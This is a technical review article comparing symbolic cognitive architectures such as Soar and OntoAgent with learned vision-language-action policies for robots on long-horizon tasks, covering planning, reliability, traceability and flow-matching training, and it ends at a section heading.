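# Symbolic cognitive architectures and learned policies for robots that must plan long tasks reliably and transparently

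## What the two kinds of robot are and what is asked of them

An autonomous robot uses sensor data to choose its own actions, without a person steering it from moment to moment. Few robots in use today are autonomous. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), most either run a fixed program or have a human operator, and they repeat a narrow sequence of tasks.

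Engineers can base a robot's decisions on two sources. The first is explicit knowledge. A symbolic system is a program that reasons over explicit statements about objects, relations and actions, such as "the thermostat is on shelf 4" or "the gripper must be empty before it picks something up". A cognitive architecture is a larger symbolic system, with a fixed set of memories and processes (for perception, goals, reasoning and action choice) that use stored knowledge to control an agent. Soar and OntoAgent are examples.

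The other source is data. A policy is a function that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. A learned policy is one that a training procedure has fitted to examples, often recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. Much current research concerns learned policies called vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction in words and output motor commands.

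### The layers of control

Either kind of robot has to sense, choose a step and move, and these jobs run at very different speeds. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes an arrangement that at least three research groups had reached more or less independently by the early 1990s. At the bottom, a controller runs feedback loops that tie sensors closely to motors, and each pass takes a short, bounded time. Above it, a sequencer selects the behaviour the controller should run now, such as following a wall or going through a doorway, and reacts when the result isn't what was intended. At the top, a deliberator does the slow work, chiefly searching for a plan, and several behaviours may start and finish before the search ends.

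Gat bases the division into exactly three layers on how each uses memory. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores information about the past, and the deliberator stores predictions about the future. Stored information can stop matching the world. A robot that took a wrong turn at step three will carry out step four in the wrong place, and Gat mentions researchers running after such robots to press the emergency stop button. But a robot with no memory loses track of the wall in front of it as soon as its sonar misses an echo.

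The current stack for humanoid robots looks much the same. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists its usual parts as a reasoning model at the top, a VLA in the middle and a whole-body controller at the bottom. Symbolic reasoning, where a robot has any, is at the top and often does the sequencing too. A language-model planner (a large language model that chooses the robot's steps while other software carries them out) is also at the top. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which one such planner, Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, had Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot fetch a bag of popcorn in response to a request phrased like everyday speech. The planner did this by calling the robot's existing functions for walking and moving its arm.

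A VLA usually sits one level lower. *τ0-VLA* (2026) describes a high-level policy that chooses the current subtask and a low-level policy that determines how to execute it. In an example from *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), one such system is asked to make a sandwich. Its high-level model produces "open the bread bag", and its low-level model moves the arms. The split is optional, though. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes these hierarchical systems from "flat" VLAs, in which a single network turns the instruction directly into motor commands.

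### One request, two robots

In *HARMONIC*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2025) gave a fetching task to a robot run by a symbolic system whose upper layer is OntoAgent. A ship's mechanic says that the engine is overheating. OntoAgent turns the sentence into a formal statement, searches its ontology (a structured store of concepts and their relations) for causes, and suggests a blocked pipe or a faulty thermostat. The thermostat turns out to be too old, so the mechanic asks for a new one. The system adopts a goal and takes a plan from a stored script, but it lacks a description of the thermostat's features, which the plan requires. It therefore follows another stored procedure and asks a teammate. After the mechanic answers, the system continues with the plan's remaining steps, which are search, hold, return and drop, and uses a memory of past events to decide where to search. A lower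 layer carries out each step, checking for collisions first. When an object resembling a thermostat comes into view, the robot halts, compares the object's features with the description, and picks it up only if they match.

Now suppose someone gives the same order to π0.7, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). A learned high-level policy takes the camera images, the task and the list of earlier subtasks, and generates the next subtask, perhaps "open the cabinet door". A second network generates images of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and regenerates them when the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. The VLA, with about 5 billion parameters, takes all this along with the positions of the robot's joints and outputs 50 successive motor targets. The robot executes 15 or 25 of them, which takes a third to half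 a second on most of the company's robots, and then starts a new batch. The system does not store a statement anywhere that the thermostat is on a shelf. The loop also has no separate step to check whether the description of the part is complete, so if the robot pauses over two similar labels, that behaviour has to come from its training.

Neither account establishes whether the robot would bring the right part. Oruganti and colleagues wrote much of the knowledge by hand and put QR codes on the objects, which gave the robot the features of whatever it was looking at. This removes most of the difficulty of grounding, which means linking a symbol such as "thermostat" to the object the sensors detect. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, and it followed them far better than its predecessors did.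 Those tests differ from finding the right part in a store room full of near-identical labelled parts.

### Five terms that come apart

Fetching the thermostat is a long-horizon task because it has many dependent steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. A wrong answer about the label ruins the search, however well the robot grasps. This dependence matters more than the task's length in minutes, although the two tend to go together. Parada says Google's newest system can manage tasks that take several minutes and hundreds of decisions more reliably than before.

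Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed over a stated range of conditions. The conditions must be stated because a robot may be reliable only within a narrow range. Gat compares two robots of the late 1980s. Herbert looked for soda cans in an office, and there is no record of it completing a retrieval flawlessly. Tooth, a much simpler machine that collected foam cups and brought them to a light bulb, ran many dozens of trials without failing. But that was all Tooth could do, and changing its task meant rewriting its control program. The number of trials also matters. A robot that fails one time in twenty still has about a 5% chance of completing sixty runs in a row without a failure, so sixty straight successes are weak evidence that a robot's failure rate is much lower than that.

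A program is deterministic if the same input and the same internal state always give the same output. Both symbolic systems and learned policies can be deterministic, although people often credit only symbolic systems with this property. A trained network with fixed weights is a fixed function. The output can vary when the program samples, as π0.7 does when it draws each batch of movements from a learned distribution, but engineers can remove that variation by fixing the random numbers. A physical robot running a deterministic program may still behave differently each time, because the light and the positions of objects change slightly and the input never repeats exactly.

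Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the facts, rules and inputs that produced it. A safety-critical setting is one in which a wrong or missing action can injure someone or do serious damage. The term describes the job and its surroundings more than the robot. For example, Huh and colleagues had a humanoid fetch medicine from a kitchen drawer for a person who had forgotten it. Fetching a snack would take the same movements, but outside a demonstration, bringing the wrong bottle could do real harm.

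A robot can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose the symbolic robot's memory puts the thermostats on shelf 4, but someone moved them last week. The robot will drive to shelf 4 every time it is reset and asked again, and its log will show which stale fact sent it there. Its behaviour is deterministic and traceable, but useless to the mechanic. Learned policies have a similar problem. Ai and colleagues explain that when the training data always show the same behaviour in a given scene, a policy will often ignore the instruction and repeat what it saw. They tested this by telling the robot to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. π0.7 handled such reversals much better than the company's earlier models.

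A robot can also succeed at a task without anyone being able to trace its reasons. π0.7 makes espresso and folds laundry about as well as models that the company had tuned for one task each, yet nobody can list the facts and rules behind a particular grip. Its subtasks are legible, and *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) credits language-model planners in general with making high-level decisions interpretable. Traceability requires more than legible subtasks, because an observer who reads "open the fridge door" can see what the robot is about to do but still cannot look up why the network wrote that line and not another.

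### Where the two kinds came from

The symbolic line starts with Shakey, which SRI's *Shakey the Robot* calls the first mobile robot able to perceive and reason about its surroundings. Between 1966 and 1972 it moved through rooms of blocks and ramps under the control of a large remote computer, following instructions such as "push the block off the platform", according to the Computer History Museum's *Shakey*. Its planner, STRIPS, described each action by an operator, which lists what must hold before the action (preconditions) and what the action changes (effects). Planners still work this way. The cognitive architectures of the 1980s, Soar among them, ran an agent continuously rather than solving one problem at a time. Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987), in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, controlled a mobile robot through explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions.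 Robots of the period sensed, planned and then acted in open loop (without looking again), although the world changed while they were planning. Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture of 1986, the best-known form of behaviour-based robotics, replaced plans and symbols with stacked layers of simple reactions, and its robots moved around the laboratory much faster than those that planned. Gat thinks that the approach reached its limit with the robot Herbert, and three-layer designs brought planning back on top of fast reactions. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the learned line from SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a job into steps, to RT-2 in 2023, the first VLA, which Google trained on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Robot foundation models such as π0.7, large networks trained across many tasks and machines, followed.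 In September 2026 people found that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could steer robot arms directly by specifying gripper positions, though it stops for seconds at a time to work out the next movement.

### The dispute

In May 2025 the robotics conference ICRA ended with a formal debate on whether data will solve robotics and automation. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) later published the debate as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports what the speakers said. Daniela Rus argued that clean physical models work in controlled environments but fail outside them, and that no first-principles model exists for jobs such as folding laundry. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As the set of demonstrations grew, the robot began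 to recover from its own mistakes, a behavior that programmers previously had to code by hand.

Leslie Kaelbling argued the other side, saying, "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't." Kaelbling believes safety-critical uses need something deeper than trial and error. Aude Billard added that real-world robot data are scarce while tasks vary endlessly, so collecting data without structure may produce brittle systems.

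These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different failures. Hand-written knowledge fails in situations that nobody thought to write down. A learned policy fails in situations unlike its training examples, and the robot may keep moving with no sign that anything is wrong. The better choice therefore depends largely on whether anyone can list in advance what the robot will encounter. That seems feasible for a store room with two hundred catalogued parts, but not for a stranger's kitchen. The "models" in the debate also included equations of motion and force as well as symbols. A robot can rely heavily on physics without any symbolic reasoning, so a win for Kaelbling's side would not necessarily be a win for cognitive architectures.

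Oruganti and colleagues argue for cognitive architectures on the grounds that every decision in their system, from the choice of goal to individual motor commands, can be traced and formally verified, while vision-language-action models (VLAs) remain opaque. They base this argument on the system's design. Their evaluation was qualitative because, they say, few existing systems were comparable enough for a controlled experiment. They plan to compare it with foundation models in future work.

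Their robot is not purely symbolic either. It uses perception models to process speech and images, and a language model to pick the best phrasing from sentences that OntoAgent has already composed. Most current systems mix the two kinds similarly, so it is more interesting to ask which part controls decisions than to compare the pure forms.

| System | What chooses the next step | What turns the step into motion |
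|---|---|---|
| HARMONIC, Oruganti and colleagues | OntoAgent, from explicit knowledge | Prepared action sequences, motion planners and controllers |
| HomeBody, Huh and colleagues | A general vision-language model | A library of skills for walking, picking, placing and opening drawers |
| Gemini Robotics 2, Parada | Gemini Robotics ER 2, a language-model planner | A VLA |
| π0.7, Ai and colleagues | A learned high-level policy, or a human coach | A VLA |
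| Direct control with GPT-6 Astra, Williams | The language model | The same language model, as gripper positions |

Besides choosing the next step, that authority includes judging when a step is finished and stopping the robot. In HARMONIC, collision checks in the lower layer can override OntoAgent's commands. In Google's system, the language-model planner itself monitors whether people come too close and triggers the stop. That planner also tracks progress. When Hansen and Xu's team had it sort video frames into five levels of task completion, it was right 57.4% of the time, ahead of the other models they compared. It did much better at identifying when a key event happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second.

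Symbolic architectures and learned policies now compete most directly at the top level of robot control. Hansen and Xu present their model as a high-level controller that can direct any vision-language-action (VLA) model. Oruganti and colleagues plan to offer OntoAgent for the same role, as the orchestrator in place of a language model.

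## How a symbolic architecture decides and plans

A symbolic system can choose each step using the knowledge it has at that moment, or it can plan a whole sequence before the robot moves. Soar mostly chooses one step at a time and plans only when it gets stuck. A classical planner always computes the whole sequence, by searching for operators that lead from a starting state to a goal. Both depend on knowledge that someone has to supply, and this is their weak point.

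### Soar's decision cycle

According to the official Soar manual, the architecture is based on the premise that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour consists of repeatedly selecting an operator and applying it to the current state. Soar has no built-in knowledge of any task, so a programmer adds it as if-then rules. These rules read and change a working memory that holds the robot's current representation of its situation as triples, such as "B1 is on T1" and "T1 has the type table". Soar does not use the ordinary meanings of these words, so replacing "block" with another word throughout the program would not change the robot's behaviour.

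One pass through the cycle has five phases. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) illustrates them with a robot that has to pick up an object it can see.

1. Input: Soar copies new sensor data into working memory, along with anything it has just retrieved from long-term memory.
2. Proposal: every rule whose conditions match working memory fires, in waves, until nothing more changes. One rule may conclude that an object no more than 8 inches away is close enough to pick up. Another proposes moving forward if the robot sees the object, is lined up with it, isn't yet close enough and has a clear path. Further rules rate the proposals, for example by marking one as better than another.
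3. Decision: a fixed procedure goes through the ratings and selects a single operator.
4. Application: rules for the selected operator fire and carry it out, here by writing a "move forward" command into the part of working memory reserved for the motors.
5. Output: Soar sends the command to the robot, and the cycle starts again.

The conclusions and proposals of the second phase last only while their conditions hold. If someone steps in front of the robot, the rule that proposed moving forward stops matching and the proposal disappears. Laird says that real-time behaviour requires a cycle time of around 50 milliseconds, and that Soar achieves this even with millions of items in long-term memory. Developers have built Soar agents for more than 20 real robots. Oruganti and colleagues, who are building a rival architecture, object that handling one operator at a time limits how fast the robot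 can respond. The objection is weaker when a separate fast layer underneath handles collisions, as in their own system.

The ratings don't always single out one operator. In the manual's main example, three blocks lie on a table and the rules propose all six possible moves as equally good. Soar then picks one at random by default, so two runs of the same program may use different moves to build the tower unless the programmer changes the setting.

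### When the rules run out

Soar reaches an impasse when its decision phase can't settle on a usable operator. This happens when no rule has proposed an operator, when several proposals remain and Soar can't choose between them from their ratings, or when Soar has selected an operator but no rule can carry it out.

Soar responds by opening a substate, a separate workspace for resolving the impasse, and runs the same decision cycle inside it. Suppose the robot selects "fetch", but no rule turns "fetch" directly into motor commands. In the substate, other rules propose smaller operators: remember this location, find the object, go to it, pick it up, return. Some of these cause further impasses, so the task breaks down level by level until it reaches commands the motors can execute. If the robot instead cannot choose between two doorways, the substate can use a model of the robot's actions to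 simulate going through each one and compare the results. Soar plans in this way and has no separate planning module.

The original state stays active while Soar works in the substate. In Laird's example, an agent cannot decide which of several blocks to move, and then a person takes away all but one. The proposals to move the other blocks lapse, leaving only one choice, so Soar drops the substate.

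Soar also learns from impasses. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces which facts in the original state the result depended on and compiles them into a new rule, a process called chunking. The next time those facts hold, the rule fires at once and no impasse arises. The current version ensures that the new rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but if that reasoning used a bad rule, the new rule repeats the mistake.

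An impasse reveals missing knowledge but not wrong knowledge. A Soar program with a false rule will select the wrong operator without delay, because the decision procedure needs only one well-rated proposal.

### OntoAgent, DIARC and ACT-R/E

OntoAgent looks for gaps more directly. *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes the four stores of knowledge it uses. The ontology covers concepts and their relations, including causal ones. Scripts describe procedures and their preconditions, results and alternative routes. Episodic memory stores past events. The situation model holds the objects, relations and events that matter to the current task, and OntoAgent updates it with new observations and remarks.

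Before executing each step of a plan, OntoAgent compares the step's preconditions with the situation model. If a precondition doesn't hold, it activates a metascript, a script for filling that kind of gap. A metascript led the robot to ask the mechanic what the thermostat looked like. OntoAgent also checks that the action is physically feasible and that the robot can carry it out immediately. People can easily inspect this kind of check because it just goes down a list. But it detects a missing requirement only if the script's author thought to include it.

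DIARC, an architecture from Tufts University, makes a similar check. According to *Can you do this?* (2020), its goal manager checks whether an action's preconditions hold in the current world state and whether the action would lead to a forbidden state. It records each step in a tree, with a justification for why the step succeeded or failed, and keeps the tree after the goal is finished. DIARC differs from Soar mainly in running perception, language, reasoning and action as parallel components, without one central cycle. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (2016) gives the example of someone in a kitchen asking for something to cut a tomato with. DIARC turns the request into a script (find, pick up, bring), looks for an object suitable for cutting, and chooses where to grasp it.

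Oruganti and colleagues write that DIARC lacks explicit metacognition (reasoning about its own knowledge and abilities). That seems too harsh, or at least to depend on a narrow definition, because DIARC uses its record of successes and failures to assess itself.

ACT-R/E is a robot version of ACT-R, an architecture that psychologists use to model how people think, including how long they take. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) finds the two architectures alike in most respects. But ACT-R limits working memory to a fixed set of small buffers, fires one rule at a time, and has no equivalent of Soar's impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains that whether and how quickly ACT-R recalls a fact depends on the fact's activation, which reflects how recently and how often the agent has used it. This human-like recall helps a robot that has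 to anticipate a tired colleague's mistakes, but it is less attractive in a robot that must avoid making mistakes itself.

### The planning problem

A robot that chooses one step at a time can reach a dead end, which is the main reason to compute a sequence of steps in advance. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) gives the standard definition of this planning problem in the usual notation, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). PDDL describes a task in two files. The domain file lists the types of entity, the predicates (properties and relations that are either true or false) and the operators. The problem file lists the particular entities, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

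A state *s* is the set of all facts that are true at one moment, and anything not in the set counts as false. Filling in an operator's blanks with particular entities gives an action *a*. Each action has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and a set that it makes false, del(*a*). The robot can take the action only if every member of pre(*a*) is in *s*. The next state is then

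*s′* = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Each action must be possible in the state left by the actions before it, and the state after the last action must contain every fact in the goal.

The Towers of Hanoi with three blocks is small enough to write out in full, and researchers have also used it to compare planners with learned policies on robot arms. Three blocks stand in a stack on position A, with the largest at the bottom. The robot has to rebuild the stack on position C, using position B as a spare, and must never put a block on a smaller one. The entities are the three blocks and the three positions. Two operators are enough, and one of them looks like this in PDDL:

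```
(:action place
  :parameters (?b ?to)
  :precondition (and (holding ?b) (clear ?to) (smaller ?b ?to))
  :effect (and (on ?b ?to) (clear ?b) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?b)) (not (clear ?to))))
```

The robot can place block *b* on *to* if it is holding *b*, nothing is on *to*, and *b* is smaller than *to*. (Every block counts as smaller than every position.) The other operator, pick, requires an empty gripper and a block with nothing on top of it. After a pick, the gripper holds the block, and whatever was underneath it is clear.

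The starting state, leaving out the size facts, which never change, is:

```
on(small, medium)  on(medium, large)  on(large, A)
clear(small)  clear(B)  clear(C)  hand-empty
```

After the robot picks up the small block and places it on C, the state is:

```
on(small, C)  on(medium, large)  on(large, A)
clear(small)  clear(medium)  clear(B)  hand-empty
```

The medium block is now clear, so the robot can pick it up. Continuing in this way gives the shortest plan:

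| Move | Block and destination | On A afterwards (bottom to top) | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small to C | large, medium | empty | small |
| 2 | Medium to B | large | medium | small |
| 3 | Small onto medium | large | medium, small | empty |
| 4 | Large to C | empty | medium, small | large |
| 5 | Small to A | small | medium | large |
| 6 | Medium onto large | small | empty | large, medium |
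| 7 | Small onto medium | empty | empty | large, medium, small |

Each move is a pick followed by a place, so the plan has fourteen steps. No shorter plan exists, because the large block can only move to C when the other two are stacked on B. Stacking them there takes three moves, and putting them back on top of the large block takes three more.

### How a planner searches and what it guarantees

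The simplest planner starts from the initial state, tries every possible action, then tries every possible action from each resulting state, and so on until it reaches the goal. In the puzzle, the only possible first action is to pick up the small block. The robot can then place it on B, on C or back where it was. If the planner discards states it has already seen, it examines at most 54, 27 with the gripper empty and 27 with a block in it.

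Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical, since twenty blocks have about 3.5 billion arrangements with the gripper empty. Practical planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising states first. A common way to estimate this is to solve an easier version of the problem in which actions never make a true fact false. In that version of the puzzle, the gripper still counts as empty after picking up a block, and the medium block still counts as being on the large one after being lifted off. The robot then needs only four steps to pick up all three blocks and place the large one on C. The real puzzle takes fourteen steps, so the estimate is poor here, but it is quick to compute and still helps guide the search. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, a planner will find a shortest plan by always extending the state with the lowest sum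 of steps taken and estimated steps remaining.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns leads from the start to the goal under the rules of the model. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. For a finite problem, a complete planner that stops without a plan has proved that none exists. Completeness assumes enough time and memory, but both are limited on a robot.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when every operator's variables have already been replaced with particular entities. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, however long the computation takes. Planning is in PSPACE because a program can guess a plan one action at a time, storing only the current state. With *n* facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so a counter of about *n* bits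 is enough to determine when the program should stop. A theorem of Walter Savitch's shows that an ordinary program can do the same without guessing, with a modest increase in memory.

Planning is also as hard as any other problem in the class, because operators can simulate a computer. The facts can record the contents of each memory cell, and the operators can carry out the machine's instructions. A plan that reaches "the machine has output yes" then exists exactly when the machine would output yes. So nobody expects a planner that is both complete and fast on every problem. One source of the difficulty is plan length. With twenty blocks, the puzzle takes only a few hundred facts to describe, but its shortest plan has 1,048,575 moves. This hardness result describes the worst case, and ordinary jobs are usually much easier. A standard planner can handle one of Kamale and Berenson's kitchen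 tasks, which involves 12 objects and 37 actions.

The more serious limit for a robot is that these guarantees hold only "with respect to the provided model", as Kamale and Berenson put it. If the programmer forgets the condition `(smaller ?b ?to)` in the place operator, a sound and complete planner will return a five-move plan: small to B, medium onto small, large to C, medium onto large, small onto medium. The plan is valid and as short as possible in that model, but its second move breaks the rules of the puzzle. If the missing rule had been there to stop a heavy part from crushing a light one, the robot would have crushed the light part even though its log contained a proof that the plan was correct.

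### How the model goes wrong

People have written most symbolic models by hand, which takes a lot of work. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated US tactical air missions in the 1990s, has more than 8,000 rules. Oruganti and colleagues say they accepted the work of acquiring domain knowledge in return for a robot whose intentions people can follow. They have written protocols to speed up the manual work and are developing tools that use language models to do part of it. Laird concedes that no Soar agent comes with a large body of common-sense knowledge, and says that Soar agents do well when restricted to specific, well-defined tasks.

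*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, a paper by Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu for a 2026 workshop at the planning conference ICAPS, includes a small example to explain PDDL to newcomers. The goal is to have block A on B and B on C. The sample plan stacks A on B and then picks up B, which the operator printed in the paper forbids because A is now on top of B. The initial state also omits the fact that the arm is empty, which the same operator requires. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that specialists make mistakes too and that such errors easily get past a careful reader. An advantage of formal models is that a standard plan-checking program would have caught the faulty plan at once.

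Careful engineers forget fewer preconditions, but no one can list them all. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. For example, placing a block also requires that it doesn't stick to the gripper, that the power stays on, and that the surface is level. Engineers write down the conditions that fail often and rely on noticing other failures when they happen.

Effects have a similar problem. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that a logical description of an action has to cover what the action leaves alone as well as what it changes, and they named this the frame problem. In the block puzzle 22 facts can change, and a place step changes five of them. Logic by itself doesn't imply that the other 17 stay as they were. PDDL settles the matter by convention: whatever an operator's effects don't mention stays the same. This keeps operators short, but it is false whenever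 something happens that no operator describes. If a colleague moves a block or the arm brushes the stack, the planner's state is wrong from then on, unless the robot looks again. Soar takes in new sensor data on every cycle, and OntoAgent consults an updated situation model before every step. A plan computed in advance needs other software to do this for it. (Oruganti and colleagues use "frame problem" more loosely, for delay: a robot drives past its target while the upper layer is still processing the camera image.)

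Even with a perfect model, a planner needs true facts to start from, so some program has to turn a camera's pixels into facts such as "the medium block is clear". This step is called grounding. In Soar, a spatial-visual system handles it by keeping a geometric model of the scene and answering requests for particular facts, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Laird describes a robot arm that passes in front of its own camera and hides a red object. A system that treated "not visible" as "not there" would delete the object from working memory. The Soar agent uses its knowledge of 3D space to work out that the arm is in the way, and keeps the object.

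Turning measurements into yes-or-no facts also discards information. Under the 8-inch rule above, an object at 7.9 inches is close enough to pick up and one at 8.1 inches isn't, so a small sensor error can change the answer. The rules that use the fact receive only the yes or no, not how close the measurement was to the limit. Oruganti and colleagues say Soar needs substantial customization to translate sensor data into symbols. That is probably fair, but their own demonstrations relied on QR codes to identify objects, so it is only a weak argument for OntoAgent.

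### Getting a machine to write the model

If writing the model by hand is the bottleneck, a robot might instead learn it from teaching, text or demonstrations. Rosie, a Soar agent, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from spoken or written instruction, including their goals, legal moves and vocabulary. It has also learned delivery and patrol tasks this way. But Laird says Rosie doesn't get very far without close human guidance, and in particular can't learn new abstract concepts on its own.

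Language models can write symbolic knowledge from a plain description. *NL2GenSym* (2025) does this for Soar's rules, and many other projects do it for PDDL. Tantakoun and colleagues compared three ways of generating PDDL on about 100 planning domains, using nine language models from 2025. They gave each model a description of the domain, its predicates and its actions, and had it write the domain file. A parser then checked the file and returned any errors for correction, up to three times.

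| How the language model writes the file | Parser accepts the first version | Parser accepts it after corrections | Match on preconditions | Match on effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once (Text2World) | 32.4% | 87.0% | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| One action at a time (NL2PDDL) | 64.9% | 93.3% | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| One part of an action at a time (Gran2Plan) | 61.1% | 92.7% | 63.6 | 70.0 |

The last two columns give F1 scores from 0 to 100, which compare the corrected file with a reference version and penalize both missing and unnecessary conditions. The parser accepted 99% of the files from the best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 writing one action at a time, but they scored only 69.4 on preconditions, so a file that parses can still describe the world incorrectly. Some of the mismatch with the reference may be harmless, because two different sets of conditions can be equivalent and the F1 score still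 counts their differences as errors. Newer models would probably do better on all of these measures.

Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that preconditions score lower because people usually state what an action does but leave its requirements implicit. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each action that a smaller model had written, the precondition score fell from 65.9 to 55.2, because reviewing models often recommended removing necessary conditions. On a robot, a missing precondition is worse than an unnecessary one. An unnecessary precondition may make the planner give up or take a detour, but a missing one lets it return a plan that can't work or isn't safe.

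Kamale and Berenson's system, PDDL-ART, receives one demonstration of the task (images plus the positions of the gripper and objects), a short description, and a list of action names without definitions. A vision-language model writes both PDDL files, and a series of checks sends errors back to it. A parser checks the grammar, and Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, checks that a plan exists and isn't empty. The vision-language model compares the starting state with the first image, and the plan with the description. A simulated robot then executes the plan. For each action, the system finds the matching part of the demonstration and tests whether the preconditions and effects give the same results in both.

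The check for empty plans matters because part of a goal can already be true when the task starts. In an oil change, for example, the cap is fastened at both the start and the end. If the model's only predicate for the cap is "fastened", the planner plans no action on it. The system has to invent a predicate like "has been opened once", which isn't visible in any single image.

Kamale and Berenson ran six simulated tasks ten times each, four in engine maintenance and two in a kitchen. PDDL-ART produced a plan that matched the demonstrated task in 56 of the 60 runs (93.3%). The best competing method, in which the same language model (GPT-5.5) reasoned step by step and wrote the action sequence directly, did so in 47 (78.3%). More than half of the difference comes from one task, changing an oil filter, where PDDL-ART succeeded in eight runs and the other method in three. On three of the tasks,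 both methods succeeded in all ten runs.

Symbolic planning alone doesn't explain the difference. Without the corrections, GPT-5.5's PDDL files led to a correct plan in only 55% of runs, well below what the same model achieved by writing the plan directly. Checks before execution raised this to 76.7%, and the comparison with the demonstration accounted for the remaining improvement. The direct method had no corrections, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would do with equivalent feedback. A formal model is useful here because a parser and a planner can check it mechanically for certain errors, which is harder to do with a bare list of steps.

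The results also come from an easy setting, where the planner assumes that the robot can see everything relevant and that actions always have their stated effects. The vision-language model that judges whether a predicate holds can be wrong, and Kamale and Berenson warn that its corrections may damage correct parts of the file. The generated domain contains only the predicates and actions inferred from the one demonstration. A demonstration in which nothing went wrong offers little evidence about conditions that merely happened to hold, such as the engine being cool enough to touch.

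## How a learned policy turns images and instructions into motion

A learned policy needs no operators, so nobody has to write down how a towel folds. During training, its network encodes whatever it learns about preconditions and effects in its numerical weights.

### Imitation learning

Most VLAs start with imitation learning. A person operates the robot by remote control while a computer stores what the robot observes at each moment (*o*, the camera images and joint positions), the instruction in words (*ℓ*), and the movements the person makes over the next second or so (*A*). Engineers call this short run of movements an action chunk. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

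*L*(θ) = −E[log *p*θ(*A* | *o*, *ℓ*)]

Here *p*θ is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded chunk, and E is the average over all recordings. The loss is low if the policy would probably have done what the person did. It has no term for whether the task succeeded, or for what would have happened if the robot had moved differently. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π*0.6* that a policy trained this way can at best match its demonstrations, and that its errors compound as the task goes on.

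The simplest policy outputs a single chunk, and training penalises its squared distance from the recorded one. (The loss above reduces to this if *p*θ is a bell curve of fixed width.) This approach fails when demonstrators do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, the movement with the lowest squared error goes straight into the cup.

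RT-2 and many later VLAs avoid this by dividing each movement into numbered bins and choosing bins one after another, as a language model chooses words. This can represent both routes, but it is slow. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards diffusion and flow matching, which refine a whole chunk at once. According to *ACG* (2025), these methods capture the variety in human demonstrations.

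### From noise to movement

Flow matching builds a chunk out of random numbers. During training, a program takes a recorded chunk *A*, fills a second chunk of the same size with random noise *ε*, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

*X* = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the person's movement. The network receives the mixture, τ and the observation (which here includes the instruction). Its output *v* should be the direction from the noise to the movement, so the loss is

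*L*(θ) = E[‖*v*θ(*X*, τ, *o*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖²]

On the robot, the program has no recorded chunk to aim for. It starts with fresh noise *X* at τ = 0 and repeatedly takes a small step of size δ in the direction *v* given by the network, replacing *X* with *X* + δ*v*. With δ = 0.1, ten steps turn the noise into a movement. Diffusion policies, which are slightly older, also remove noise in steps but follow a different path.

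This is still a squared error, so it may seem odd that the robot doesn't hit the cup. A one-number version shows why. Let −1 mean passing on the left and +1 passing on the right, with the demonstrators evenly split. The best possible network for this case has an exact formula:

*v*(*x*, τ) = (tanh(*x*τ/(1 − τ)²) − *x*)/(1 − τ)

The tanh term is the average of the two sides, weighted by how likely each one is given the current mixture *x*. If the starting noise is 0.5, the values after every second step are 0.41, 0.35, 0.40, 0.69 and 1.00. The value shrinks at first because a mixture that is mostly noise carries little information about the side, so the average is close to zero. By the middle of the process, the right-hand route is more likely, and the remaining steps lead there. A start of −0.5 ends at −1. The random start therefore determines which route the robot takes, and the robot doesn't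 average the two.

### π0 as a worked case

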